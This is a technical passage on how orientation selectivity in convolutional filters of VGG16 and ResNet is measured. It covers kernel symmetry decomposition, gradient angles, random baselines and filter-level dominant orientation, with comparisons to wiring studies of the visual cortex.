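# Orientation selectivity of convolutional filters across the layers of image classification networks

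## Convolutional filters, orientation, and two meanings of "similar wiring"

An image classification network takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. In a convolutional neural network, a sequence of layers does most of the computation. Each layer slides many small learned filters across the output of the layer before it. Some of these filters respond strongly to an edge at one angle and weakly to edges at other angles. Neuroscientists call this property orientation selectivity and described it in the visual cortex of cats decades before anyone trained such a network. Antinucci and Hindges (2018) note in *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates* that the filters in a network's first layer or layers typically become tuned to edge orientation during training.

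It is less clear how later layers use these oriented filters. Each filter in the second layer receives the output of every filter in the first, and training determines how it combines them. It may favour earlier filters whose orientation resembles its own. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, a master's thesis by Frija-Altarac (2025), found some evidence of this in VGG16, a widely studied network from 2014. The small grids of weights in one layer tended to share the orientation of the filters they take input from. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one trained network and the only control was a network with random weights. The thesis describes the result as preliminary. "Favour" can also mean two different things, and the VGG16 result bears directly on only one of them.

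### A convolutional layer as a table of kernels

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. To produce one new channel, a convolutional layer uses a separate kernel, a small grid of weights that is usually 3×3, for each incoming channel. The kernel slides over its channel, and at each position the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The layer then sums these results over all incoming channels and adds a constant. The kernels that produce one output channel together form a filter, so a filter in VGG16 has three kernels in the first layer and 512 in the last convolutional layer.

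Writing $X_i$ for incoming channel $i$, $K_{ij}$ for the kernel with which filter $j$ reads it, and $b_j$ for the constant, output channel $j$ is

$$Y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i K_{ij} * X_i\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

The star stands for the sliding multiplication. ReLU, or rectification, sets negative values to zero and leaves the others alone.

The weights of a layer then form a table, with a row for each input channel, a column for each filter and one kernel in each cell. Column $j$ contains the kernels of filter $j$. Row $i$ contains the kernels applied to channel $i$, which is the output of filter $i$ in the previous layer. To compare orientations across layers, one checks the kernels in column $i$ of one layer's table against those in row $i$ of the next layer's table. The first layer of VGG16 has 192 kernels, while a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels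 has 262,144.

After ReLU, no channel contains a negative value, so a positive weight can only raise the next filter's sum and a negative weight can only lower it. It is therefore reasonable to call these weights excitatory and inhibitory. This does not apply to the first layer, because preprocessing usually subtracts the average colour from each pixel and leaves inputs of both signs.

### VGG16 and ResNet

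Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a family of networks to test how much depth alone improves accuracy. One of them, VGG16, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The convolutional layers all use 3×3 kernels, and their number of channels rises from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last. At five points, a max-pooling step replaces each 2×2 patch of a channel with its largest value, which halves the width and height of the map but keeps the channels separate and in the same order. Units in deeper layers cover a larger area of the image. Even without pooling, two stacked 3×3 layers cover a 5×5 patch of their input, and three cover 7×7.

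VGG16 is convenient for measuring wiring because each convolutional layer takes input only from the one before it, which gives twelve consecutive pairs to compare. In four of these pairs, a pooling step separates the two layers, but each channel still corresponds to the filter that produced it.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which groups layers into blocks and uses a skip connection to add each block's input to its output. The result is $y = F(x) + x$, where $F$ is the function computed by the layers inside the block. In ResNet-50, the version that recurs in this literature, most of the network consists of 16 such blocks, each with a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution and another 1×1 convolution. A 1×1 kernel is a single number, so it has no orientation, but a layer of them mixes all the channels together. A 3×3 kernel in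 one block therefore does not directly take as input the output of a 3×3 filter in the block before.

Neither network is close to the state of the art any more, as Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) acknowledge in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, which has the same title as the thesis. They chose the two networks for their simple, well-known structure.

### Orientation, direction and the gradient angle

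Orientation is the angle of an axis, so it repeats every 180°. A vertical edge turned through 180°, for example, is still vertical. Direction repeats every 360°, like a compass heading. Kernels have both an orientation and a direction. A kernel whose weights rise from left to right responds to a step from dark to light, and the same kernel with its signs reversed responds to a step from light to dark. These two kernels have opposite directions but the same orientation, because both respond to vertical edges.

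Two orientations can differ by at most 90°, so axes at 10° and 170° are 20° apart, not the 160° that simple subtraction gives. Two unrelated axes differ by 45° on average if all angles are equally common, but by much less if most filters in the layer share one axis.

In neuroscience, "direction" usually refers to motion, and the choice of period also changes the result there. In the visual cortex model from *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, motion-tuned excitatory units were most likely to connect when they preferred the same direction or opposite directions. If the difference in preference is measured over 360°, the half of those connections that join units with opposite preferences appear maximally dissimilar.

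The gradient angle of a kernel is the direction in which its weights increase, measured counterclockwise from rightward. It is perpendicular to the edge that the kernel responds to, so a gradient angle of 0° corresponds to a vertical edge, and a gradient angle of 90°, with weights increasing from bottom to top, corresponds to a horizontal edge. A whole filter's dominant orientation is the axis along which the gradients of its kernels mostly lie, so it follows the same convention. A unit's preferred orientation is the angle of the edge or stripe that drives the unit most strongly. For a simple edge filter, the dominant and preferred orientations differ by 90°, so anyone comparing weights with responses has to convert one of them first.

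### Spatial alignment and like-to-like weighting

The claim that deeper filters respond preferentially to similarly oriented inputs could mean two things. The first, spatial alignment, concerns the pattern inside each kernel. A kernel applied to a channel of vertical edges might itself have a left-to-right gradient, so that its gradient angle matches the dominant orientation of the filter that produced the channel. The second, like-to-like weighting, concerns how much weight each channel receives. A unit that prefers vertical edges might have larger positive weights from earlier units that also prefer vertical edges, whatever the pattern of those weights within the 3×3 grid.

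A layer with two incoming channels is enough to separate them. Let channel V come from a filter for vertical edges (dominant orientation 0°) and channel H from a filter for horizontal edges (90°). To keep the arithmetic simple, a vertical edge puts a 1 in every cell of one column of V and leaves H at zero, and a horizontal edge puts a 1 in every cell of one row of H and leaves V at zero. Consider two filters in the next layer, with kernel rows listed from top to bottom:

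| | Kernel on V | Kernel on H | Best response to a vertical edge | Best response to a horizontal edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | (−1 0 1), (−1 0 1), (−1 0 1) | (1 1 1), (0 0 0), (−1 −1 −1) | 3 | 3 |
| Filter B | (3 3 3), (2 2 2), (1 1 1) | (−1 −1 −1), (−1 −1 −1), (−1 −1 −1) | 6 | 0 |

Filter A has perfect spatial alignment because its kernels on V and H have gradient angles of 0° and 90°, each matching the filter that supplies its input. But it gives the two channels equal positive weight and responds equally to vertical and horizontal edges, so it has no like-to-like weighting.

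Filter B, by contrast, has all its positive weight on V and responds to a vertical edge in any of the three columns. A horizontal edge brings its sum to −3, which ReLU sets to zero. Its weighting is as like-to-like as possible, but its kernel on V has a gradient angle of 90°, the largest possible mismatch with V, and its kernel on H is flat and so has no gradient angle.

Spatial alignment also doesn't depend on the sign of the weights. If we add 2 to every weight in filter A's kernel on V, each row becomes (1 2 3), and the kernel is both aligned and excitatory. Multiplying this kernel by −1 turns its gradient through 180° but leaves the gradient's axis unchanged. The kernel is as well aligned as before, but every vertical edge now suppresses the unit.

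Frija-Altarac measured spatial alignment, but the thesis concludes that oriented kernels "operate preferentially on similarly oriented filters", which sounds more like a claim about weighting. Strong alignment would partly support that claim if all the kernels of a filter shared a single axis, because the filter's steepest kernels would then tend to take input from earlier filters with that same axis. It would still be unclear whether those kernels excite or inhibit.

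### Where the question comes from

The idea that oriented units might collect input from units like themselves comes from the study of the visual cortex, where both kinds of wiring appear early on. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed an explanation for the oriented cells they had found in cats, and *Mechanisms of Orientation Selectivity in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe, 2016) reviews later work on it. The cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex have roughly circular receptive fields (the patch of the visual scene that affects a cell) and respond about equally to every orientation. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that an oriented "simple" cell adds up the signals of relay cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. An edge along that line excites them all at once, and a threshold removes the weaker response to other edges. Later recordings from connected pairs of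 relay and cortical cells supported their proposal. In this scheme, the simple cell's preferred orientation comes entirely from where its inputs lie, since the inputs have no preferred orientation to match. The same is true of the first layer of a convolutional network, whose inputs are the red, green and blue channels.

"Complex" cells respond to a suitably oriented edge over a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each receives converging input from simple cells with the same preferred orientation and scattered receptive fields, which is closer to filter B. Testing this like-to-like rule requires knowing both what cells respond to and which of them connect. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* summarises work in mice showing that neurons with similar orientation preferences are more likely to connect, and that similar responses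 to natural scenes predict connection even more strongly. These biases are not large. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* describes the tendency as weak among nearby excitatory cells and somewhat stronger at long range.

The largest test so far uses MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings of neural activity with an electron microscope reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) traced connections from 148 neurons to 4,811 partners. The main control was a set of neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the same axon, and so could have connected, but formed no synapse with it. Connected pairs responded more alike than these unconnected pairs, both within and between cortical areas. The study also modelled each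 neuron to separate what it responds to from where its receptive field lies. Similarity in what neurons respond to predicted synapses beyond the effect of proximity, while closeness of receptive fields generally did not. The effects are statistically clear but can be small; for example, the correlation between synapse size and response similarity was 0.032.

Position and orientation can also interact. According to *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites*, inputs whose receptive fields lie along a neuron's preferred axis tend to share its orientation, both in a model and in mouse cortex. This helps detect long edges, because natural images contain many edge segments that continue one another. A convolutional kernel could do the same for channel V with a positive middle column and negative columns on either side. Such a kernel is oriented, but its left and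 right halves mirror each other, so it has no gradient angle and a measure of spatial alignment would miss it.

Artificial networks also show some evidence of like-to-like wiring. Ding and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, on a simple image classification task, and found more connections between similarly responding units than before training. They compared the units' overall responses, not orientation. *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* (2025) is closer to the case of convolutional filters. It added sideways connections between the channels of a layer and found that channels with similar input kernels also had similar outgoing connections. This differs from like-to-like wiring because two channels can send their output to the same places without being connected to each other.

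The MICrONS study suggests that comparisons of preferred orientation need a control for local bias. Across primary visual cortex, connected neurons had more similar preferred orientations than unconnected controls. Within layer 2/3, one of the upper layers of the cortex, connected and unconnected neurons had equally similar orientations. Ding and colleagues attribute this to an excess of neurons with similar preferences in the piece of cortex they studied, so almost any pair would match. The final layers of VGG16 have a comparable bias, since their filters drift towards one shared orientation. A network with random weights lacks this bias, so it cannot serve as a control for it. VGG16 also has no unconnected pairs of filters in adjacent layers to compare with, because every filter has a kernel for every incoming channel. The nearest equivalent is a shuffle control, which keeps all the trained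 kernels and filters but randomly reassigns which earlier filter feeds which kernel, and then repeats the measurement.

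## Finding the orientation of a single kernel from its weights

Spatial alignment compares a kernel's gradient angle with the orientation of an earlier filter, so measuring it requires an angle for every kernel. Finding the angle of a 3×3 kernel takes only a few additions and subtractions. The result is reliable when the kernel looks like an edge. Kernels that look like bars are just as oriented, but the same arithmetic gives them either no angle or a meaningless one.

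### Splitting a kernel into nine patterns

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, writes a grid of numbers as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. For a 3×3 kernel there are nine of them:

| Pattern | Rows from top to bottom | Divisor | After a 180° turn | Part of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1 1 1), (1 1 1), (1 1 1) | 3 | unchanged | symmetric |
| Horizontal gradient | (−1 0 1), (−1 0 1), (−1 0 1) | √6 | sign flips | antisymmetric |
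| Vertical gradient | (1 1 1), (0 0 0), (−1 −1 −1) | √6 | sign flips | antisymmetric |
| Saddle | (−1 0 1), (0 0 0), (1 0 −1) | 2 | unchanged | antisymmetric |
| Vertical bar | (−1 2 −1), (−1 2 −1), (−1 2 −1) | √18 | unchanged | half of each |
| Horizontal bar | (−1 −1 −1), (2 2 2), (−1 −1 −1) | √18 | unchanged | half of each |
| Broken bar, vertical | (−1 2 −1), (0 0 0), (1 −2 1) | √12 | sign flips | antisymmetric |
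| Broken bar, horizontal | (−1 0 1), (2 0 −2), (−1 0 1) | √12 | sign flips | antisymmetric |
| Checkerboard | (1 −2 1), (−2 4 −2), (1 −2 1) | 6 | unchanged | symmetric |

Dividing each pattern by its divisor gives it a squared weight of 1. The coefficient that measures how much of a pattern a kernel contains is then the sum of the cell-by-cell products of the two grids. The square of this coefficient is the part of the kernel's squared weight that comes from that pattern, and the nine squares add up to the kernel's whole squared weight.

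Only three coefficients matter for the gradient angle and the sum part:

$$s = \frac{\text{all nine weights}}{3}, \qquad g_x = \frac{\text{right column} - \text{left column}}{\sqrt 6}, \qquad g_y = \frac{\text{top row} - \text{bottom row}}{\sqrt 6}$$

The gradient angle is $\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(g_y, g_x)$, where $g_x$ is positive to the right and $g_y$ is positive upward. Software that computes the standard transform returns the horizontal gradient with the opposite sign, because its pattern for that gradient is positive on the left. Coefficients from such software need that sign flipped first, or a gradient at 45° will come out at 135°.

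### A worked example

For example, the squared weights of the kernel with rows (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) add up to 21. The weights themselves add up to 9, so $s = 3$ and the sum part is 9. The right column adds up to 6 and the left column to 0, so $g_x = \sqrt 6$, which contributes 6. The top and bottom rows also add up to 6 and 0, so the vertical gradient contributes another 6, and the gradient part is 12. The sum and gradient parts together make 21, so the other six patterns are absent.

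The weights rise equally fast to the right and upwards, so the gradient angle is 45°. The kernel responds most strongly to an edge that runs from upper left to lower right with its bright side at the upper right.

To find the antisymmetric share, β², we first compute the kernel's symmetric part by replacing each corner with the average of the four corners and the middle cell of each side with the average of those four cells, leaving the centre unchanged. In this kernel the corners (1, 3, −1, 1) average 1, the side cells (2, 0, 2, 0) average 1, and the centre is 1, so the symmetric part is a grid of ones whose squared weights sum to 9. Subtracting it from the kernel leaves an antisymmetric part whose squared weights sum to 12, so β² = 12/(9 + 12), or about 0.57.

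The two squared weights add up because averaging over rotations and reflections is an orthogonal projection, a property that *Leveraging Kernel Symmetry for Joint Compression and Error Mitigation* (2026) uses to train networks with symmetric kernels. The symmetric part contributes nothing to the angle. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) notes the resulting drawback that highly symmetric kernels respond the same way to edges of different orientations.

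The divisors are easy to get wrong. The formula for the transform in Frija-Altarac's thesis omits them, while Shukla and Toews (2026) include them in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information*. Without the divisors, the squared coefficients of the example are 81 for the sum and 27 for each gradient, which lowers the gradient's share from 57% to 40%. The angle does not change, because the error affects both gradients equally.

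The correct scaling also makes it simple to estimate how much noise changes the angle. If each weight has an independent error with standard deviation σ, so does each gradient coefficient, and the error in the angle is roughly σ divided by the length of the gradient, in radians. The gradient in the example is √12 ≈ 3.5 long, so an error of 0.5 in each weight changes the angle by about 8°. If the gradient were a tenth as long, the same noise would make the angle unusable.

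### Oriented kernels without a gradient

A vertical bar, with three rows of (−1, 2, −1), is about as oriented as a 3×3 kernel can be, but it has no gradient angle because its halves mirror each other. Its β² is nevertheless 0.5. The corners average −1, the centre is 2, and the side cells (2, −1, −1, 2) average 0.5, so the symmetric part has rows (−1, 0.5, −1), (0.5, 2, 0.5), (−1, 0.5, −1). Its squared weights sum to 9, out of 18 for the whole kernel. The other 9 comes from the remainder, which has 1.5 above and below the centre, −1.5 to its left and right, and zeros elsewhere. The remainder distinguishes a vertical bar from a horizontal one, whose remainder has the opposite signs.

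The difficulty comes from the word "antisymmetric". In one dimension, it means only that reversing the row of weights flips every sign. Frija-Altarac and Toews use this rule to introduce the two parts of a kernel, which they call "even" and "odd". For two-dimensional kernels, however, they average over all eight rotations and reflections of the square and call everything left over odd. Shukla and Toews more explicitly describe the antisymmetric part as what remains after averaging the cells at each distance from the centre. This remainder includes any departure from radial symmetry. A bar looks the same after a 180° turn, so it is not odd in the usual sense, but it changes under a 90° turn and therefore leaves a remainder.

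Dzhezyan and Cecotti (2019) treated these symmetries separately in *SymNet*, training networks whose kernels had to obey one of several rules, including mirror symmetry about an axis, symmetry under a 180° rotation, and a change of sign under a 180° rotation. A bar satisfies the first two rules, and a pure gradient satisfies the third. Six of the nine dimensions of a 3×3 kernel are antisymmetric in the thesis's sense, but only four of these change sign under a 180° rotation. The other two are the saddle and the difference between the two bars.

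Those two dimensions hold the angle of a bar. Let $b_v$, $b_h$ and $q$ be the sums of products of the kernel with the vertical bar, the horizontal bar and the saddle, before applying the divisors. A least-squares fit of a quadratic surface to the nine weights then gives the long axis of a bright bar as

$$\psi = \tfrac12 \operatorname{atan2}\!\left(\frac{q}{4},\ \frac{b_h - b_v}{6}\right).$$

For the vertical bar, $b_v = 18$ and the other two are zero, so ψ = 90°. For a diagonal bar with rows (−1, −1, 2), (−1, 2, −1), (2, −1, −1), $q = 6$ and the bar terms are zero, so ψ = 45°. If the line in the middle is negative, the formula gives the direction across it rather than along it. Gradient angles also point across the structure, so comparing them with ψ for a bright bar requires rotating ψ by 90° first.

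A slightly imperfect bar causes more trouble than a perfect one. Adding 0.1 to the top right weight of the vertical bar gives it a gradient angle of 45°, although the gradient accounts for only about 0.02% of the kernel's sum of squared weights. The thesis represents each kernel as an arrow at its gradient angle, whose length is the size of the whole antisymmetric part. For this kernel, the arrow is about 50 times longer than the gradient, and its direction is unrelated to the bar. Using $\sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}$ as the length is safer because it gives such a kernel almost no influence.

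The symmetric part has a similar problem. The thesis and the paper approximate the symmetric part by the sum and the antisymmetric part by the gradient. The thesis gives the example of a kernel with rows (−2, 2, −1), (1, −1, 3), (−1, 0, 0). Its squared weights total 21, with 14 in the symmetric part and 7 in the antisymmetric part. But the sum accounts for only 0.11 of the 14 and the gradient for 2.67 of the 7, and most of the symmetric part is a checkerboard pattern.

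Trained kernels fit the approximation better than this example. According to the thesis, the sum and the two gradients account for 79% of the squared weight in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50, compared with about 33% in random kernels. Networks can also keep most of their accuracy with these three patterns alone. Still, more than a third of the squared weight in ResNet50's 3×3 kernels lies in patterns that don't affect the gradient angle.

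### The random baseline

A β² of 0.57 indicates slightly less antisymmetry than the average for random weights. If the nine weights are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, their squared weight spreads evenly, on average, over the nine dimensions. Three dimensions are symmetric (the centre, the average of the corners and the average of the side cells) and the other six are antisymmetric, so the mean of β² is 6/9, or 0.67.

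Frija-Altarac derives the full distribution from this count. The squared weight of each part follows a chi-squared distribution, with six degrees of freedom for the antisymmetric part and three for the symmetric part. The antisymmetric share of the total then follows

$$\beta^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}(3,\ 1.5).$$

The thesis calls a kernel symmetric if β² is at most 0.25, antisymmetric if it is at least 0.75, and mixed in between. With these limits, about 40% of random kernels are antisymmetric, 57% are mixed and only 3% are symmetric.

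Larger kernels start out even more antisymmetric, because symmetry ties together more of their cells. A 5×5 kernel has six symmetric dimensions out of 25, so its β² follows Beta(9.5, 3), with a mean of 0.76. For a 7×7 kernel, β² follows Beta(19.5, 5), with a mean of about 0.80. Comparing β² between ResNet50's first layer, which has 7×7 kernels, and its 3×3 layers therefore requires correcting for kernel size.

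β² is also a poor test of whether a kernel has a real gradient. In random 3×3 kernels, the gradient's share of the squared weight follows Beta(1, 3.5), with a mean of 2/9. The worked example has the same value, 0.57, for both measures. About 69% of random kernels have a β² at least that high, but only about 5% have a gradient share that high. A study of edge orientation should therefore report the gradient share next to each angle. Every random kernel has a gradient angle too, and all angles are equally likely.

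### Symmetry changes with depth

Training moves kernels away from this baseline in a direction that depends on the layer. In both VGG16 and ResNet50, the thesis finds mostly antisymmetric kernels in the early layers and mostly symmetric ones in the deeper layers. The result for the deeper layers is more surprising, because chance alone makes 40% of kernels antisymmetric but only 3% symmetric, so these layers have changed a great deal since initialisation. The two networks differ somewhat, which Frija-Altarac tentatively attributes to architectural features such as skip connections.

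These counts cover only the strongest kernels. Frija-Altarac ranked the filters in each layer by the size of their weights, kept the top 10%, then kept the top 10% of the kernels within those filters. In VGG16's widest layers, that leaves about 2,600 of 262,144 kernels. The choice rests on the assumption that small weights matter little. The weaker 99% might show a different trend, and repeating the count for them would be easy.

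A kernel with a β² near zero treats all orientations alike, so it can't be aligned with kernels in other layers. Because of this trend, any orientation comparison in the deep layers depends on the strongest kernels, which are a minority, and on whatever weak gradients the others have.

In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of each layer's mean kernel, rather than of individual kernels, in networks including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and Inception models. The mean kernels in the internal layers tended to be symmetric about their centres, unlike individual units. More symmetric layers were associated with more consistent outputs when the image was shifted or flipped. Frija-Altarac and Toews cite the study as showing that this symmetry increases towards the output.

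Individual kernels can be asymmetric even when their mean is symmetric. Suppose half the kernels in a layer have three rows of (0, 1, 2) and the other half have three rows of (2, 1, 0). Each has a β² of 0.4 and a clear horizontal gradient, but the gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, so the mean kernel is flat. Averaging can show that the layer has no overall preference for left or right, but only a count over individual kernels, like the one in the thesis, can show whether they are oriented.

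### Fitting a wave to each kernel

An older approach handles edges and bars with the same model. A Gabor filter is a striped wave that fades with distance from its centre. Centred on a dark-to-bright step, it looks like an edge; centred on a stripe, it looks like a bar. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, fitted filters of this type to the kernels of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. Their model is

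$$e^{-|\mathbf{x}|^2/\sigma^2}\big(\cos(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}) + i\sin(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\big),$$

where **x** is the position in the kernel, σ sets how quickly the wave fades, and **u** points across the stripes and sets their spacing. The cosine part is bar-like and the sine part is edge-like. The direction of **u** is the kernel's orientation, in the same convention as the gradient angle.

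For each kernel, Hadji and Wildes chose **u** and σ by least squares and recorded the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the fit and the weights. In all three networks, most errors were around 0.01 or lower. AlexNet's median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in every later one. First-layer errors were larger in ResNet50 and largest in VGG16, but both networks' later-layer errors were similar to AlexNet's. The worst fits were mostly to kernels that were flat or had no visible structure. They conclude that oriented filters predominate at every layer.

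The errors don't establish this, because they are in the same units as the weights. A common initialisation scheme gives the weights of a 3×3 layer with 512 input channels a standard deviation of about 0.02. Fitting such a kernel with all zeros would give an RMS error of about 0.02, as good as the medians for AlexNet's later layers. To interpret their errors, Hadji and Wildes added noise to an ideal filter and found that an error of 0.04 corresponds to noise of about 6% of the filter's range of values, but this holds only for kernels with weights as large as that filter's. A convincing test would divide each error by the magnitude of the kernel's weights and run the same fit on random kernels, since three adjustable parameters can account for a fair part of any nine weights.

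Hadji and Wildes also propose an explanation for why such filters appear. If a kernel slides over an endless wave of regular stripes, the output has stripes with the same angle and spacing, and only their strength and position change. Such waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution. A kernel is small, so it can hold only a local piece of a wave, and a wave that fades from its centre is an oriented bandpass filter. On this account, the architecture leads networks to learn oriented filters at every layer, whatever images they are trained on. In support, they cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 work, in which a layered network developed oriented filters from random noise.

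The usual explanation is that natural images are full of edges. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, give evidence that image statistics shape the first layer. They measured how strongly its filters, taken together, respond to each principal component of small image patches (roughly, each spatial frequency). These profiles were nearly identical across random starting weights, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and almost uncorrelated with the profiles before training. Training on random labels gave much the same profile as training on the true ones, so usefulness for recognising objects cannot be the cause.

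Chowers and Weiss then derived a formula for a simplified network without ReLU, in which the profile depends only on the variance of the patches along each component, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Its predictions correlated at about 0.9 or higher with the profiles of real networks. When they amplified one component in every training image, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted, which architecture alone does not explain.

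The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The profile describes a whole layer's sensitivity to different frequencies. Some ways of mixing the filters would destroy the orientation of each one but leave the profile unchanged, so the profile cannot show whether individual filters are oriented. The eigenfunction argument applies equally to an untrained network with random kernels, so it does not show what training adds. The evidence favours a role for image statistics in the first layer, but for deeper layers neither study separates the two explanations.

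### Sorting kernels into types

A third approach is to look for recurring shapes among the kernels without assuming a shape in advance. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to depthwise convolutions, in which each filter has a single kernel and reads a single channel. Separate 1×1 convolutions mix the channels. Many newer convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt, use this design, often with 5×5 or 7×7 kernels.

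The researchers subtracted the mean from each kernel, scaled it to a fixed length and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each kernel with a single number. Each training set contained more than a million kernels. As that number moved from 0 to 1, the reconstructions passed through about ten recognisable shapes, which they labelled by hand. These included a bright centre with a dark surround, the reverse, crosses of both signs, and the first and second derivatives of the centre-surround shape, which look like edges and bars respectively.

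A kernel counted as classified if its shape was close enough to one of the reconstructions. This was true of 95% of the kernels in a small ConvNeXt and of over 97% in its successor, ConvNeXt V2, but of only 57% in ConvMixer, another network with depthwise kernels. Second derivatives were the rarest of the main types in ConvNeXt V2. If they were also the rarest in VGG16, ignoring bars would have little effect, but the study does not show that they are.

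In ConvNeXt V2, crosses became more common in later layers, while centre-surround shapes and first derivatives became rarer. Ideal crosses and centre-surround shapes are both symmetric in the thesis's sense, so part of this change replaces one symmetric type with another. But the decline in first derivatives matches the loss of gradients in the deep layers of VGG16 and ResNet50.

A follow-up paper, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025), describes eight typical ConvNeXt kernels as differences of a smoothing filter. A reduced ConvNeXt limited to these eight idealised shapes was almost as accurate on ImageNet, the standard photo classification dataset, as one that learned its own kernels.

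Ordinary convolutions seem to lack such types. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in random samples of VGG and ResNet kernels. This need not contradict the thesis's finding that three patterns account for 79% and 62% of the squared weight. Kernels that mix a sum and a gradient in any proportion and at any angle would not form separate groups, even if each kernel were simple. Visual inspection would miss the concentration of weight in three patterns, which appears only when one sums the squared coefficients over many kernels.

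### Choosing a method

For edges in 3×3 kernels, the gradient angle is the best choice, provided that the gradient share is reported with it. It uses all the weights in the outer rows and columns, needs no fitting and has a known random baseline. For bars in 3×3 kernels, the quadratic formula is the equivalent choice. A kernel with both a large gradient and a strong bar has two angles, and it is better to record both than to choose one. A wave fit is less suitable for kernels this small because covering everything from edges to bars takes five parameters (phase, strength, σ and the two components of **u**) to describe nine weights.

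Clustering is more useful for identifying the shapes a network contains than for measuring alignment. Its derivative types are only horizontal or vertical, so it cannot distinguish 20° from 40°. The autoencoder also worked poorly on 3×3 kernels, so Babaiee and colleagues switched to k-means for those, a simpler method that assigns each kernel to the nearest of a fixed number of averages.

With larger kernels the gradient angle becomes unreliable even for edges, because the gradient pattern spans the kernel's full width. Consider a 7×7 kernel whose rows are all (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1). At its centre the weights rise from left to right, like a vertical edge. The cosine gradient holds only 8% of the kernel's squared weight and points left, because the outer columns outweigh the inner ones. A wave fit would recover both the orientation and the spacing of the stripes, and 49 weights are enough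 to fit the extra parameters.

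## Giving a whole filter one orientation

Spatial alignment compares a kernel with the earlier filter that supplies its input, so the filter needs an angle too. A filter in VGG16 can have 512 kernels, each with its own gradient angle. Frija-Altarac finds the axis along which the kernels spread out most and calls it the filter's dominant orientation. Averaging the angles doesn't work, because the kernels of one filter often share an axis but point in opposite directions along it.

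### From many arrows to one axis

The thesis plots a filter's kernels in one plane, using the arrows described earlier, whose length is the magnitude of the whole antisymmetric part. Some captions describe the points as gradient components instead, which would make the arrows shorter. The companion paper by Frija-Altarac and Toews adds the kernel's sum part as a height above this plane. Its main text does not analyse dominant orientation, so the evidence on whole filters comes only from the thesis.

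The next step is to compute the covariance matrix of the arrow tips. It contains the variance $a$ of the horizontal coordinates, the variance $c$ of the vertical ones and the covariance $b$ between the two. Its leading eigenvector points in the direction of greatest spread, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure the spread along and across that direction. For a 2×2 matrix both have a simple formula:

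$$\theta = \tfrac12 \operatorname{atan2}(2b,\ a-c), \qquad \lambda_{1,2} = \tfrac12\Big(a + c \pm \sqrt{(a-c)^2 + 4b^2}\Big).$$

An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so the result is an axis and not a direction.

Suppose a filter has four kernels with gradient vectors (3, 1), (2, 0), (−2, −1) and (−3, 0). The vectors add up to zero, so their average has no direction. The squares of the horizontal coordinates add up to $a = 26$, the squares of the vertical coordinates to $c = 2$, and the products of the two coordinates to $b = 5$. We can use these totals because dividing them by the number of kernels would not change the axis. The dominant orientation is then ½ atan2(10, 24), or about 11°, and the eigenvalues are 27 and 1.

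### What the plots show

Frija-Altarac plots the five strongest filters from a middle layer and a deep layer of VGG16 and ResNet50, and an appendix shows the ten strongest from every layer. In the middle and deep layers, the points tend to lie on both sides of the centre, along a line through it, a pattern Frija-Altarac calls bipolar. In the deep layers the line is vertical, so these filters mostly compare the top of a patch with the bottom.

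This evidence is visual. The thesis gives no count of bipolar filters, and ten filters are only 2% of a 512-filter layer. Random kernels point in all directions, so they also produce arrows on both sides of the centre. Training concentrates the arrows along one axis.

First-layer filters have only three kernels, for red, green and blue, and in the strongly oriented filters all three usually point the same way. These filters look grey because they weight the three colours alike, and they respond to differences in brightness. In a few filters one kernel points the opposite way, which produces a colour gradient such as yellow to blue. The remaining filters are mostly symmetric and coloured, and have little orientation.

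The contrast probably arises because red, green and blue rise and fall together in most photographs, so a filter for brightness edges needs all three kernels to have gradients in the same direction. Deeper channels carry different features, which need not occur in the same place. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to grass. A filter applies three rows of (−1, 0, 1) to the fur channel and three rows of (1, 0, −1) to the grass channel. If an active channel has the value 1, the sum reaches its maximum of 6 where fur fills the right column and grass fills the left. The two gradients point in opposite directions along one axis because the filter detects a boundary between two different features.

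Frija-Altarac likens the bipolar pattern to an earlier finding that units that prefer one orientation also respond when the stimulus is rotated by 180°. However, the fur and grass filter has the bipolar pattern but doesn't respond to the rotated stimulus. Rotating its best stimulus by 180° puts the fur on the left and the grass on the right, so the sum is −6 and the output is zero.

### When the covariance gives the wrong axis

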